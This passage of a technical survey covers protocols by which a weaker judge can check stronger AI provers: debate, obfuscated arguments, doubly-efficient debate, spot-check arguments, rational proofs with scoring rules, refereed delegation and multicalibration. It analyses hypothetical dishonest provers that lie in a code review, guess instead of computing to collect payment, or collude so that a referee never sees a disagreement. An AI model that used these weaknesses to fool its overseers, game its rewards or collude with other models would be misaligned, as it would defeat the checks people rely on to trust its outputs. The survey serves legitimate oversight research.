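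Researchers also disagree about whether a debater who knows an answer can always give an argument the judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a reason to think such an argument exists. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and on a standard assumption any computation can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But even a modest polynomial slowdown can make the human-checkable argument far too long to write.

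Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Alice could in principle state how well it worked on each half of the training data and let Bob challenge one of the figures, but neither player would remember the data in enough detail. In her 2025 comments, Barnes cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated text. It may know what a sentence means and still have no compact argument for its translation. She says such cases may be relatively rare, but they show that knowing an answer is not enough to win a debate about it.

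The remaining hope is a protocol that can tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor. If she answers that none does, he can prove her wrong. But if she answers "I don't know", the judge needs some reason to believe that the test question is as hard as the original. The paper leaves open how to make this precise. It also gives puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions for which Bob cannot efficiently create a test question whose answer he knows.

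Barnes would like a protocol that can detect when the debaters could easily find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the primality proof is correct, so their failure to find an error is good evidence that there is none, but failing to find a factor in an interval is not good evidence that the interval contains none. A protocol that could tell these cases apart would let the judge trust some honest arguments that are both long and fragile.

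Prover-estimator debate, which lets Bob express doubt without locating the flaw, rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. Barnes was impressed by its theory but did not think it solved the original examples. When Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked whether she had already realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the guarantee that a correct claim wins, she said she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject true claims that have no simpler argument.

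## Protocols in which honest play costs little more than the task

An obfuscated argument works because Alice leaves most of it unwritten, so Bob has to guess where the flaw is. If she must write out every step, and each step is small enough for a person to judge, Bob can redo the work and look for the first wrong step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al.) builds a family of protocols on this idea.

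In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the task is a computation of *T* steps, each either a mechanical operation or a question of up to *m* bits to the human-judgment oracle. The honest debater runs in polynomial time, while the judge does much less work and asks the oracle few questions. Honesty must win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Ideally, honest debating would take about as long as the task itself, and the protocols come close to this.

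### One challenged step

Suppose the company reviews Alice's code change with a checklist. The new code opens files in 500 places. For each one, a reviewer answers whether the code checks the file's owner first. The checklist then updates a running verdict, which stays "safe" only while every answer is yes. The transcript has 1,000 entries, alternating between answers and verdicts.

The 317th opening lacks the check, but Alice claims that the final verdict is "safe", so she has to write something false. Suppose she writes "yes" for the 317th answer, which is entry 633. Bob runs the same checklist, predicting what a reviewer would say, and finds that his transcript first differs from hers at entry 633. He sends the judge that number. The judge asks a human reviewer this one question, the reviewer answers no, and Bob wins. If Alice instead writes the true "no" but leaves the next verdict at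 "safe", Bob points to entry 634. The judge then needs no human answer, because the verdict plainly does not follow from the entries before it.

Bob must pick the first difference, because later entries may follow correctly from an earlier false one. Every transcript with a false final verdict contains a first false step, and every entry in a correct transcript survives a challenge, so extra computing power does not help Alice or Bob lie successfully.

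The honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time. The logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of the position in memory and is about 20 for a million steps. The judge needs O(*m* log *T*) time and at most one oracle query, which holds only if the judge can look up single entries without reading the whole transcript.

If the judge has to read every message, the debaters can use the halving method from the PSPACE theorem, in which Alice gives the memory contents at successive midpoints. Honest players again need O(*T* log *T*) time. The judge again makes O(1) queries, a fixed number, but takes O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the amount of memory. With a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 memory states, or 200,000 bits. Unlike in the PSPACE theorem, the honest players only have to run the task.

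### When reviewers disagree

In the second version, the oracle answers yes with some probability. Alice states this probability for each step, and the debaters then draw the recorded answer together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is at most Alice's stated probability. If she stated 0.75 and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3 and the answer is yes. As long as one player chooses at random, the other cannot steer the outcome. The protocol keeps the numbers secret through cross-examination, requesting each one from a separate copy of the debater.

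Bob may stop the debate at any step where he thinks the stated probability is wrong. In the caffeine review, for example, Alice might state that 75 percent of experts would see a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent. If Bob never objects, the last entry of the transcript decides the debate.

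Alice could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over *T* steps these errors could change the result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by at most *K*δ. The honest debater then needs O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time, and the judge needs O(*K*² + *m* log *T*) time and O(*K*²) queries. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the reward gap is at least 0.4, compared with two millionths for the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified a variant of this theorem in the proof checker Lean.

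The judge saves effort only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. The 500-item checklist fails this test because its *K* is about 500, far larger than the square root of the number of questions. If the code is safe and reviewers are unanimous, the final verdict is always "safe", but if each yes becomes only 99.9 percent likely, the chance of that verdict falls to 61 percent. Putting each question to nine reviewers and taking the majority reduces *K* to about 6, because a small shift in opinion rarely changes a majority, but it makes the transcript about nine times as long.

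Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the challenged question. This number does not grow with *T*, but it is impractical for labelling one training example. Making the tolerance in the proof ten times looser reduces the number to about 200,000, but also reduces the advantage of honesty. The theorem is better read as showing how the required resources grow than as a protocol ready for use.

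### Claims with a written witness

The first two versions assume that somebody has already written a procedure that settles the question. In the third, Alice first writes a witness, which is a proposed solution that a *T*-step procedure can check. The debaters then run one of the earlier protocols on that check. For example, a researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn without saying how to find out. Alice's witness would be a plan for the review with a justification for each part, and the procedure would check the justification and carry out the plan.

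The bounds are the same as before, except that *T* is now the time needed to check the witness, excluding the time needed to find it. If a good plan exists but Alice cannot find it, she loses a debate about a true claim. An honest Bob needs no witness, because he only has to find an error in the check of whatever Alice proposes.

### What the guarantee costs

Alice has to write out the whole human-checkable argument, which takes a million steps in the earlier example of a thousand learned shortcuts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a worse case, in which a model has learned fast rules of thumb from its training data and the human-checkable argument is about as long as the entire dataset. An O(*T* log *T*) guarantee is then useless in practice. Expanding only the challenged shortcut would avoid this work but make obfuscated arguments possible again.

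The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately. In the version with fixed answers, one wrong prediction anywhere in Alice's transcript lets Bob defeat a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems, and leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough. They envisage running the debate after training without any human answers and trusting Alice's output unless Bob objects, which makes accurate predictions even more important. Even accurate predictions would not correct the reviewers' own mistakes, and the paper lists as an open problem that debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

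### Why one prover is not enough in general

All these protocols need a second AI that redoes the work and reports what it finds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes that two AIs have equal abilities and proper incentives to debate, and that one of them is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate does not require equal abilities, because an honest player who can do the task beats any opponent. The other two conditions are harder to dismiss. If searching for flaws takes a lot of effort, as in the earlier code-review game, Bob may not look for them.

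Alice could instead try to convince the judge alone, but *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this cannot work efficiently for every computation with a black-box oracle. The paper uses a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated.

A parity question illustrates the proof. Alice claims that an odd number of 500 oracle answers are yes, when the true number is even. She picks one of the 500 questions at random and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the answer to that question were reversed. A judge who asks only five questions has a 1 percent chance of asking that one. Otherwise, everything the judge sees is the same as if the claim were true. A judge who reliably accepts true claims will therefore accept this false one almost as often. In a debate,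 Bob would name the reversed answer, and the judge would expose it with a single query.

For any time bound *t*, some *t*-step computation requires the judge to ask a number of questions proportional to *t*. This holds even if Alice and the judge exchange many messages. It also holds if Alice must run in polynomial time, because her trick takes hardly more computation than honest play. But human judgments are not coin flips, and the theorem does not rule out protocols that exploit structure in the oracle or the computation.

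### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues first assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle answers are wrong. The definition accounts for wrong answers that change later queries. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers.

In their simplest protocol, Alice runs the computation and lists every question and answer. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which commits her to its contents. She then gives a short cryptographic proof that she knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation accepts when it uses the list's answers. The judge picks 2/ε random positions, Alice reveals those entries, and the judge asks the oracle those questions. If ε is 1 percent, the judge asks 200 questions, however long the list is. If more than 1 percent of the answers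 are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is at most 14 percent. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct.

With unlimited computing power, Alice could find two lists with the same fingerprint and switch between them. Cryptographers therefore call this protocol an argument, meaning that it is sound only against provers limited to polynomial time, whereas a proof is sound against provers of any power. Doubly-efficient debate does not need this limit on a dishonest player.

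Chen and colleagues also construct proofs for robust computations. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads only a few entries of a long list and must reject only if the list is far from every acceptable one. Alice supplies the entries the judge asks for, and the judge checks those answers with the oracle. A second interactive proof shows that the questions are the ones the computation would have asked. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the proof has to work backwards through the questions level by level. Alice first sends a checksum for each level so she cannot change the list during the proof.

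It is an open question how many real tasks are robust. The checklist is not robust, because a single "no" decides the result. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That helps against random noise, but a dishonest prover can concentrate the false answers on one question. If nine reviewers answer each of the 500 questions, five false answers out of 4,500 can reverse the result. However many reviewers answer each question, falsifying about one answer in a thousand is enough. To catch this, the sample would need about 2,000 questions, four times as many as the original checklist. Spot checks are therefore better suited to claims that rest on broad evidence than to claims that a single flaw would refute.

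### Oracles with more structure

The second assumption of Chen and colleagues is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Two different polynomials of degree at most *D* agree at no more than *D* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and commits to both. The judge picks a random point, Alice reveals the values of both polynomials there, and the judge asks the oracle whether the second value is the right answer to the first. If any of Alice's answers is false, applying the oracle to the question polynomial gives a different polynomial from the answer polynomial, and the two almost never agree at a random point. With a total degree of a billion and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that they agree is about 3 in 10³⁰.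 The judge therefore needs only one oracle query, even if the computation is not robust.

The random point usually does not correspond to a real question, so a human reviewer could not answer it. The method suits databases better because a standard construction extends any table of bits to a low-degree polynomial. Someone trustworthy still has to evaluate that polynomial at the random point.

Another approach is to have the oracle sign its answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, mainly study whether a judge can check an output without learning the confidential data behind it. They prove that this is impossible in general, even with debate. But if the oracle digitally signs each answer, Alice can collect the signed answers and give a short cryptographic argument that they support her claim. This works for every computation with an oracle, and the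 judge never has to query the oracle. When the oracle is a person, however, that person must answer every question Alice uses and sign each answer. Alice can't substitute her own predictions of the answers, so the method does not save human labour. It is more promising for laboratory instruments or databases, which can easily sign many answers.

### What each protocol requires

In the table, *n* is the input length, *k* is the number of oracle questions in the computation, and *h* is the depth of the circuit that carries out the computation. The questions fall into *r* levels, and those in each level can depend on answers from earlier levels. The single-prover bounds omit logarithmic factors and any dependence on question length and security parameters.

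| Protocol | Honest player's time | Liar's computing power | Judge's time | Oracle queries by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a full transcript | O(*T* log *T*) | Unlimited | O(*m* log *T*) | At most 1 |
| Debate by halving | O(*T* log *T*) | Unlimited | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Debate with noisy judgments | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | Unlimited | O(*K*² + *m* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |
| Proof for a robust computation | Polynomial | Unlimited | *r*(ε*kh* + 1/ε + *n*) | *r*/ε |
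| Argument for a robust computation | Polynomial | Polynomial time | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε |
| Argument with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial | Polynomial time | *n* | 1 |

A polynomial bound is much weaker than O(*T* log *T*), since it would allow an honest prover to take *T*² or *T*³ steps. For a million-step task, *T*² is a million times as many steps as the task itself takes. Chen and colleagues leave to future work whether their protocols can run efficiently in practice. The judge's time in their proofs still grows with *k*, although a computer can do that part and only the oracle queries need people.

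Spot checks tolerate slightly more mistakes from an honest player than debate with fixed answers does, but still few. If Alice mispredicts 1 percent of human answers, a check of 200 random entries finds an error 87 percent of the time. To pass the check nine times out of ten, she can get only about one answer in 2,000 wrong.

Debate needs an honest and diligent Bob to repeat Alice's work. A single-prover protocol avoids this duplication and does not depend on a second AI's motives, because the judge chooses what to check. Both require people to specify the computation that would settle the question, even if they could never carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write such a specification. Debate with a witness partly addresses this problem, because Alice supplies the plan and people only have to specify how to check it.

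## Paying a prover to compute honestly

Unlike debate and spot checks, which work by exposing false claims, a judge can leave a claim unchecked and pay for it under a rule that makes the truth the most profitable answer. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced this approach. The prover sends whatever maximises its expected payment, and is neither honest nor malicious. The judge computes the payment in polynomial time from the messages and some coin flips. It then accepts the answer, because a prover maximising its expected payment would have told the truth.

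### The Brier rule

Suppose Alice knows the probability *p* of some event, and the judge will only see whether the event happens (*b* = 1) or not (*b* = 0). She reports a probability *q*. If the judge pays her 1 − |*b* − *q*|, Alice does best by exaggerating. When *p* is 0.75, a truthful report earns 0.625 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.75.

The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, squares the error and pays 1 − (*b* − *q*)². Alice's expected payment is then

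*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*, so misreporting *p* as *q* costs her (*q* − *p*)². In the example, she now earns 0.8125 by reporting the truth and 0.75 by reporting 1, a loss of 0.25². Azar and Micali use a version that pays twice as much, which also doubles the loss from lying.

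A scoring rule is strictly proper if only a truthful report maximises the expected score. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, but there is no limit to what a forecaster can owe after assigning a tiny probability to something that then happens. The Brier rule keeps every payment between 0 and 1, which suits a judge with a fixed budget.

### Counting without checking

Azar and Micali apply the rule to a problem with no known efficient algorithm. A logical formula has *n* true/false variables, and the judge wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ settings make it true. Alice claims *y* of them do. The judge flips *n* coins to pick one setting, evaluates the formula there, and pays Alice by the Brier rule with *q* = *y*/2ⁿ. The probability that a random setting makes the formula true is the true count divided by 2ⁿ, so Alice's expected pay is highest when she reports the true count.

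The judge's work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. Alice doesn't have to write a proof, so playing honestly takes no more computation than the count itself. But the rule gives her very little reason to do the count.

Suppose the judge wants to know whether more than half of the settings of 40 switches work, and the true fraction exceeds one half by 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If Alice reports exactly one half, the judge gets the wrong answer, but she loses only (2⁻²⁰)² = 2⁻⁴⁰ of the maximum payment, or about 10⁻¹². Trying every setting takes about a trillion evaluations. If that costs her one dollar, the judge has to raise the maximum payment above $1.1 trillion to make counting worthwhile, and would then pay about three quarters of it. For any ordinary payment, Alice does better to report one half without counting. As in the machine games of Halpern and Pass, a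 small charge for computation changes which strategy is best.

Alice can also do a little work by trying *N* random settings and reporting the fraction that succeed. Her expected loss is then *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which is at most 1/(4*N*). When each trial costs her a hundred-millionth of the maximum payment and *p* is near one half, she does best to stop after about 5,000 trials. A judge with a computer could run those trials too, so the rule is more useful when the judge's own samples are expensive, such as human verdicts. The judge can then use one verdict to set the payment for an estimate that Alice bases on thousands of predicted verdicts.

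### What payments add

The class PP consists of questions about whether more than half of the possibilities satisfy an easy test. Azar and Micali prove that one round of payment can settle every question in PP, whereas an ordinary one-message proof with a randomised judge can settle only those in MA, which is a smaller class on standard assumptions. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) shows that one round can settle exactly the questions in PP if the messages are limited to about log *n* bits.

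The problems solvable in a fixed number of rounds make up the counting hierarchy, in which majority questions contain other majority questions. Suppose a formula has two groups of 20 switches. The judge asks whether, for most settings of the first group, most settings of the second make the formula true. The judge picks a random setting of the first group and pays Alice for the inner count. Her answer determines the bit *b* that the judge uses to score her claim about the outer count.

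Now Alice has a reason to lie. She could always answer yes to the inner question, then claim that every setting of the first group passes and collect the full second payment. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments. If the smallest possible loss from a lie is Δ, they multiply each successive payment by Δ/(1 + Δ), so that all later payments total less than Δ. Here Δ is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the second payment is at most about 10⁻¹², and misstating the outer count by one setting costs Alice about 10⁻²⁴.

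With polynomially many rounds, rational proofs can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, as can ordinary interactive proofs and debate with optimal play. Paying the prover therefore reduces the number of rounds needed, but does not let the judge decide more problems when this many rounds are allowed.

### How large the reward gap has to be

If honest computation costs the prover *C* and a wrong answer reduces its payment by Δ, the judge can make honesty worthwhile by multiplying all payments by at least *C*/Δ. A smaller Δ therefore requires a larger budget.

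A small version of the counting protocol can be applied to the 500-item checklist for the code change. Alice reports how many of the 500 openings have the ownership check, and the judge has a reviewer check one at random. If the right number is 499 and she reports 500, she loses on average (1/500)², or four millionths, of the maximum payment. If the maximum is $100, she loses 0.04 cents, far less than the review would cost her.

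Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study how much a judge can learn when every wrong final answer must cost the provers at least a set share of the budget. The provers work as a team and share one payment. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during questioning, so the judge can compare their answers. Even if a wrong answer must cost a constant share, the team can settle every question in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long certificates. A single paid prover cannot do this, assuming that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. If a wrong answer may cost a smaller share, the team can settle still more questions, and two provers and three rounds are always enough. However, these provers have unlimited computing power, and no real system could write out an exponentially long certificate.

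Weaker judges also have to accept easier problems in exchange for stronger incentives. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, study one-round proofs for a judge with only about log *n* bits of memory and randomness. If a wrong answer must cost the prover at least 1/γ of the budget, such proofs solve exactly the problems that reduce to about γ questions in NP, all asked at once. They also study judges who run in logarithmic time, which is too little to read the whole input. With a constant number of message bits, such a judge can still solve the problems computed by constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which output yes when enough of their inputs are yes. Integer division is one of these problems. Adding a second prover does not let the judge solve more.

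Their work also shows how to replace variable payments with a verdict. The judge can award a fixed prize with probability equal to the payment, which leaves Alice's expected reward unchanged. If the best expected payment is noticeably higher on all yes-instances than on all no-instances, the result is an ordinary interactive proof. The counting protocol doesn't meet this condition, because an honest prover earns about 0.75 whether the fraction is just above or just below one half. Winning the prize is therefore no evidence for either answer, and the judge has to rely on Alice's motives.

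### Provers with limited time

A prover who must count a trillion settings is of little practical use. Rational arguments instead assume that the prover runs in polynomial time, which allows the judge to use cryptography. In *Rational Sumchecks* (2015), Guo, Hubacek and colleagues describe their 2014 result that one round is enough for problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, with a judge who takes less time than reading the input would take. Without the cryptographic assumption, the known protocols for these circuits used one round per layer.

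The same researchers later extended rational arguments to every problem in P. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2023) call their construction for polynomial-time computations the first practical one. These protocols make the honest prover's work feasible on real machines, but a prover must still prefer doing that work to guessing.

### Many cheap answers against one good one

Raising the payment can make one honest answer worth computing, but it does not help if Alice can use the time to answer other questions badly. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) analyses the counting protocol for lists of *n* bits, where an honest count takes *n* steps and a random guess takes one. If the maximum payment is 1, a random guess earns about 2/3 on average, so two guesses earn more than any single honest answer. In the time an honest prover needs for one list of 500 bits,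 a guesser can answer 500 lists and earn over 300 times as much. Multiplying the payments scales both incomes equally, so the guesser still earns more.

Subtracting what a guess earns would not solve the problem either, because Alice can adapt her guess to the kind of task. If most code changes are nearly clean, she can report 500 out of 500 every time. When one check is missing, she still earns 0.998, almost exactly what an honest reviewer earns.

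Campanelli and Gennaro call a protocol sequentially composable if a prover who spreads the effort of one honest computation across several tasks cannot earn noticeably more than the honest reward for one. A sufficient condition is that reward grows no faster than effort, so that a prover who does 10 percent of the work earns at most about 10 percent of the pay. The definition applies to inputs drawn at random, because a prover might have memorised the answer for any particular input.

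Their protocol resembles recursive debate, except that a coin flip, rather than Bob, decides which value to question. Alice states the output of a circuit and the two values that enter its last gate. The judge checks that gate, flips a coin to choose one of the two values, and asks how Alice obtained it. They continue down to the input, and the judge pays a fixed amount if every check passes and nothing otherwise. A false output requires at least one false value at each level, so the judge catches it with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ in a circuit of depth *d*.

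This is the same small probability that protects an obfuscated argument. The general proof of composability requires enough repetitions to push a liar's chance of success below one over the number of gates. For a tree of about 1,000 gates and depth 10, the judge would need around 7,000 repetitions, far more work than evaluating the circuit. Campanelli and Gennaro reduce the repetitions to a constant for the fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing whose circuit has a very regular structure. They also must assume that Alice computes before the questions start, which a judge could try to enforce by demanding immediate replies.

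The result also assumes that a prover who does a fraction γ of the work has little more than a γ chance of getting the right answer. This is plausible for a long numerical output that nobody can guess, but false for a yes-or-no safety review in which 90 percent of changes are safe, because a prover who does no work and always answers "safe" is right 90 percent of the time.

### Two servers and a referee

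Refereed delegation replaces the finely tuned payment with competition. A client gives the same computation to several servers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) prove in *Refereed delegation of computation* that the client can determine the correct result as long as at least one server is honest.

If two servers report different results, their computations must have diverged at some step. The client finds that step by the halving method from doubly-efficient debate, except that the servers send short cryptographic fingerprints of the machine's state instead of its full contents. When the client finds a step where the fingerprints match before it and differ after it, it runs that step itself and rejects any server that got it wrong. The method works for any efficiently computable function, and a prototype handles Windows programs. A one-round version for circuits of low depth needs no cryptographic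 assumption.

The reward gap no longer depends on how close a wrong answer is to the right one. If the client pays a prize of 1 to the server whose answer survives, or splits it when the servers agree, then a server in the 40-switch example that reports one half against an honest rival loses its whole share instead of 10⁻¹².

If a guess is always wrong and honest computation costs *c* < 1/2, a server earns more by computing than by guessing, whatever its rival does. But two servers that both guess the same answer earn 1/2 each, while two that both compute earn 1/2 − *c* each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which computing is defection, and the client needs both servers to defect. Copies of one AI model that make the same guess, or servers that meet repeatedly, may well not defect.

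*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. Fingerprinting a large model after every training step would be slow, so each server saves only some checkpoints. In a dispute, the servers rerun the segment in which they diverged, saving checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 percent of the training run. The referee then finds the step where they diverged, compares fingerprints of the individual operations within it, and recomputes only the first operation that differs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

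Honest servers must produce identical bits, which ordinary hardware does not guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that always adds in the same order, which makes a language model with a billion parameters take around 60 percent longer to run. They put the total overhead, including the second server, at less than tenfold, compared with at least ten-thousandfold for a cryptographic proof.

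Predictions of human judgment are harder to reproduce exactly. Two honest AIs may disagree about what a reviewer would say, so we can't conclude from the first difference between them that either is dishonest. The version of doubly-efficient debate for noisy judgments suits these cases better.

### Refereed learning

A client may also want to know which of two AI models is more accurate when each test requires an expensive experiment. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives the example of models that predict how proteins interact. If two provers advise the client and at least one is honest, the client can run a single experiment and choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. With one prover, the client would have to test almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

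The comparison depends only on the inputs where the two models disagree. The learner randomly samples on the order of 1 + 1/ε² of these inputs and asks the provers for the correct answers. If the provers contradict each other, the learner tests one disputed input and from then on believes whichever prover was right.

Drawing the sample is the difficult part, because the models may disagree on only a handful of the 2ᵈ possible inputs, where *d* is the input length in bits. The learner picks a random position in the ordered list of disagreements and asks the provers which input is there. To confirm the answer, the learner needs to know how many disagreements come earlier in the list. The provers settle that number by halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate.

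As in that debate, honest play can be infeasible, because the provers may need to examine all 2ᵈ inputs. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that, under standard assumptions, no general protocol with this guarantee avoids exponential work, even if everyone can read the models' code. The provers can be efficient in special cases, for example when each model depends on only about log *d* known input bits.

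Also allowing a small absolute error η greatly reduces the work required. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, and ignoring constant factors, the provers run both models on about 100,000 random inputs and carry out about 100 experiments. But once a prover's model has an error below η, the learner may be unable to tell it from a better one, in which case the prover earns nothing by improving it further. Under a purely relative comparison, a prover still has reason to improve its model until the error reaches zero, provided that the reward covers the cost of the extra computation.

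## Honest probabilities relative to a bounded checker

The Brier rule rewards Alice for reporting the probability she believes, but some claims are either true or false and too hard for either debater to settle. In the factoring example, exactly one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor of *x*, so the true probability is 1 for that interval and 0 for the other nine. Bob can't work out which one it is, so he gives each a probability of 10 percent. All ten numbers are wrong, but nobody can improve on them without learning something about where the factor lies. Bob can still count as honest under a weaker standard, which requires only that a checker with limited computing power can't tell his probabilities from the truth.

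### Calibration overall and within groups

A predictor that assigns a probability to each case is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction *v* of the cases to which it assigns probability *v*. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 code changes and 100 turn out to have a flaw. A predictor that assigns 10 percent to every change is calibrated. But 60 of the 200 changes that touch the code for file permissions have a flaw (30 percent), compared with 40 of the other 800 (5 percent). Anyone who can see which files a change touches can tell that the predictor is wrong about both groups.

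*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a problem of fairness. A bank could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community but would put its creditworthy members at a disadvantage. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated, up to an error α, on every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and the collection may contain every large enough group that a circuit of a given size can identify. In the earlier example, a predictor that assigns 30 percent to permissions changes and 5 percent to the rest is multicalibrated for those two groups.

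Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. For any set of predictors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error at most 6α above that of the best one in the set.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, only requires the average prediction in each group to be right. If every change has a 50 percent chance of a flaw, a predictor that outputs 0 or 100 percent at random, with equal probability, is right on average in every simple group, but it is badly calibrated because only half of the changes it marks 100 percent have a flaw.

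### Outcomes that a test cannot tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from the checker instead. A test receives a random case and an outcome, and answers 1 or 0. The outcome is either what really happened or a random draw from the predicted probability. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with error ε, if every test *A* in the class satisfies

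|Pr[*A* answers 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[*A* answers 1 on drawn outcomes]| ≤ ε.

One test outputs 1 if a change touches permissions and has a flaw. On real outcomes, it outputs 1 for 60 of the 1,000 changes, or 6 percent. On outcomes drawn from the flat 10 percent prediction, it outputs 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. The test's advantage is the difference, 4 percentage points, which equals the share of changes that touch permissions (20 percent) times the error in their average prediction (20 percentage points).

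Any group defines a test in this way. Conversely, any test defines two groups, the cases where it outputs 1 when given "flaw" and the cases where it outputs 1 when given "no flaw". A test that also takes the prediction as input can select the members of a group that received a particular prediction, and so can check calibration within the group. Dwork and colleagues prove that outcome indistinguishability for such tests is equivalent to multicalibration, with some loss in the error parameters. For tests that don't take the prediction as input, it is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

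A stricter requirement is that tests cannot tell the predicted probabilities themselves from the true ones. Suppose the truth is always 0 or 1, and a test rejects with probability equal to the gap between the real outcome and the stated probability. This test never rejects the true probabilities, and it rejects the predicted ones with probability equal to their average distance from the truth. To pass, a predictor has to be close to the truth on average, which Bob can't do when the truth is infeasible to compute.

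### How much the checker may see

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. In the table, *s* is the size of the tests, *d* is the number of bits that describe a case, and *k* is the number of questions a test may ask the predictor.

| Access | What a test sees | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The case and the outcome | O(*s*/ε²) |
| Sample | Also the prediction for that case | O(*s*/ε²) |
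| Oracle | Also predictions for up to *k* cases of its choice | *s* × *k*^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The predictor's whole program | *d*^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The last row allows tests whose size is polynomial in the length of the program. None of the bounds depends on how hard the truth is to compute, but only the first two are practical. With ε = 0.1, the exponent in the third row is already on the order of 100.

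Oracle access makes such a difference because a test can use the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Suppose each case is a question about how many groups of mutual friends a social network contains. To check a count of groups of five, a test can query the predictor for the number of groups of four among each person's friends, add up the answers and divide by five. This takes little computation, but it relies on the predictor being right about groups of four, which another test can check using groups of three. A predictor that passes all these tests must count large groups correctly, which researchers believe to be very hard. Using a version of this argument, Dwork and colleagues show that if counting is as hard as they assume, no bound polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε can hold for oracle access. They conclude that when courts use software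 to predict reoffending, auditors should be able to query it, because a list of past predictions allows only weaker tests.

### Building the predictor step by step

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, needs a version for several subclaims at once. Let *Z* be the set of possible outcomes. For three subclaims, each true or false, |*Z*| = 8. The true answer *g* puts all its probability on the correct combination, and Bob's predictor *h* assigns each input *x* a probability distribution over *Z*. A test *f* takes the input, an outcome *z* and the distribution *h*(*x*), and returns a number between −1 and 1. Its advantage is its average value on true outcomes minus its average value on outcomes drawn from *h*. These tests have sample access, since they receive Bob's probabilities for the input in question but can't query him about other inputs.

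The construction works as follows:

1. Give every outcome the probability 1/|*Z*| on every input.
2. Look for a test whose advantage is at least δ in either direction. If there is none, stop.
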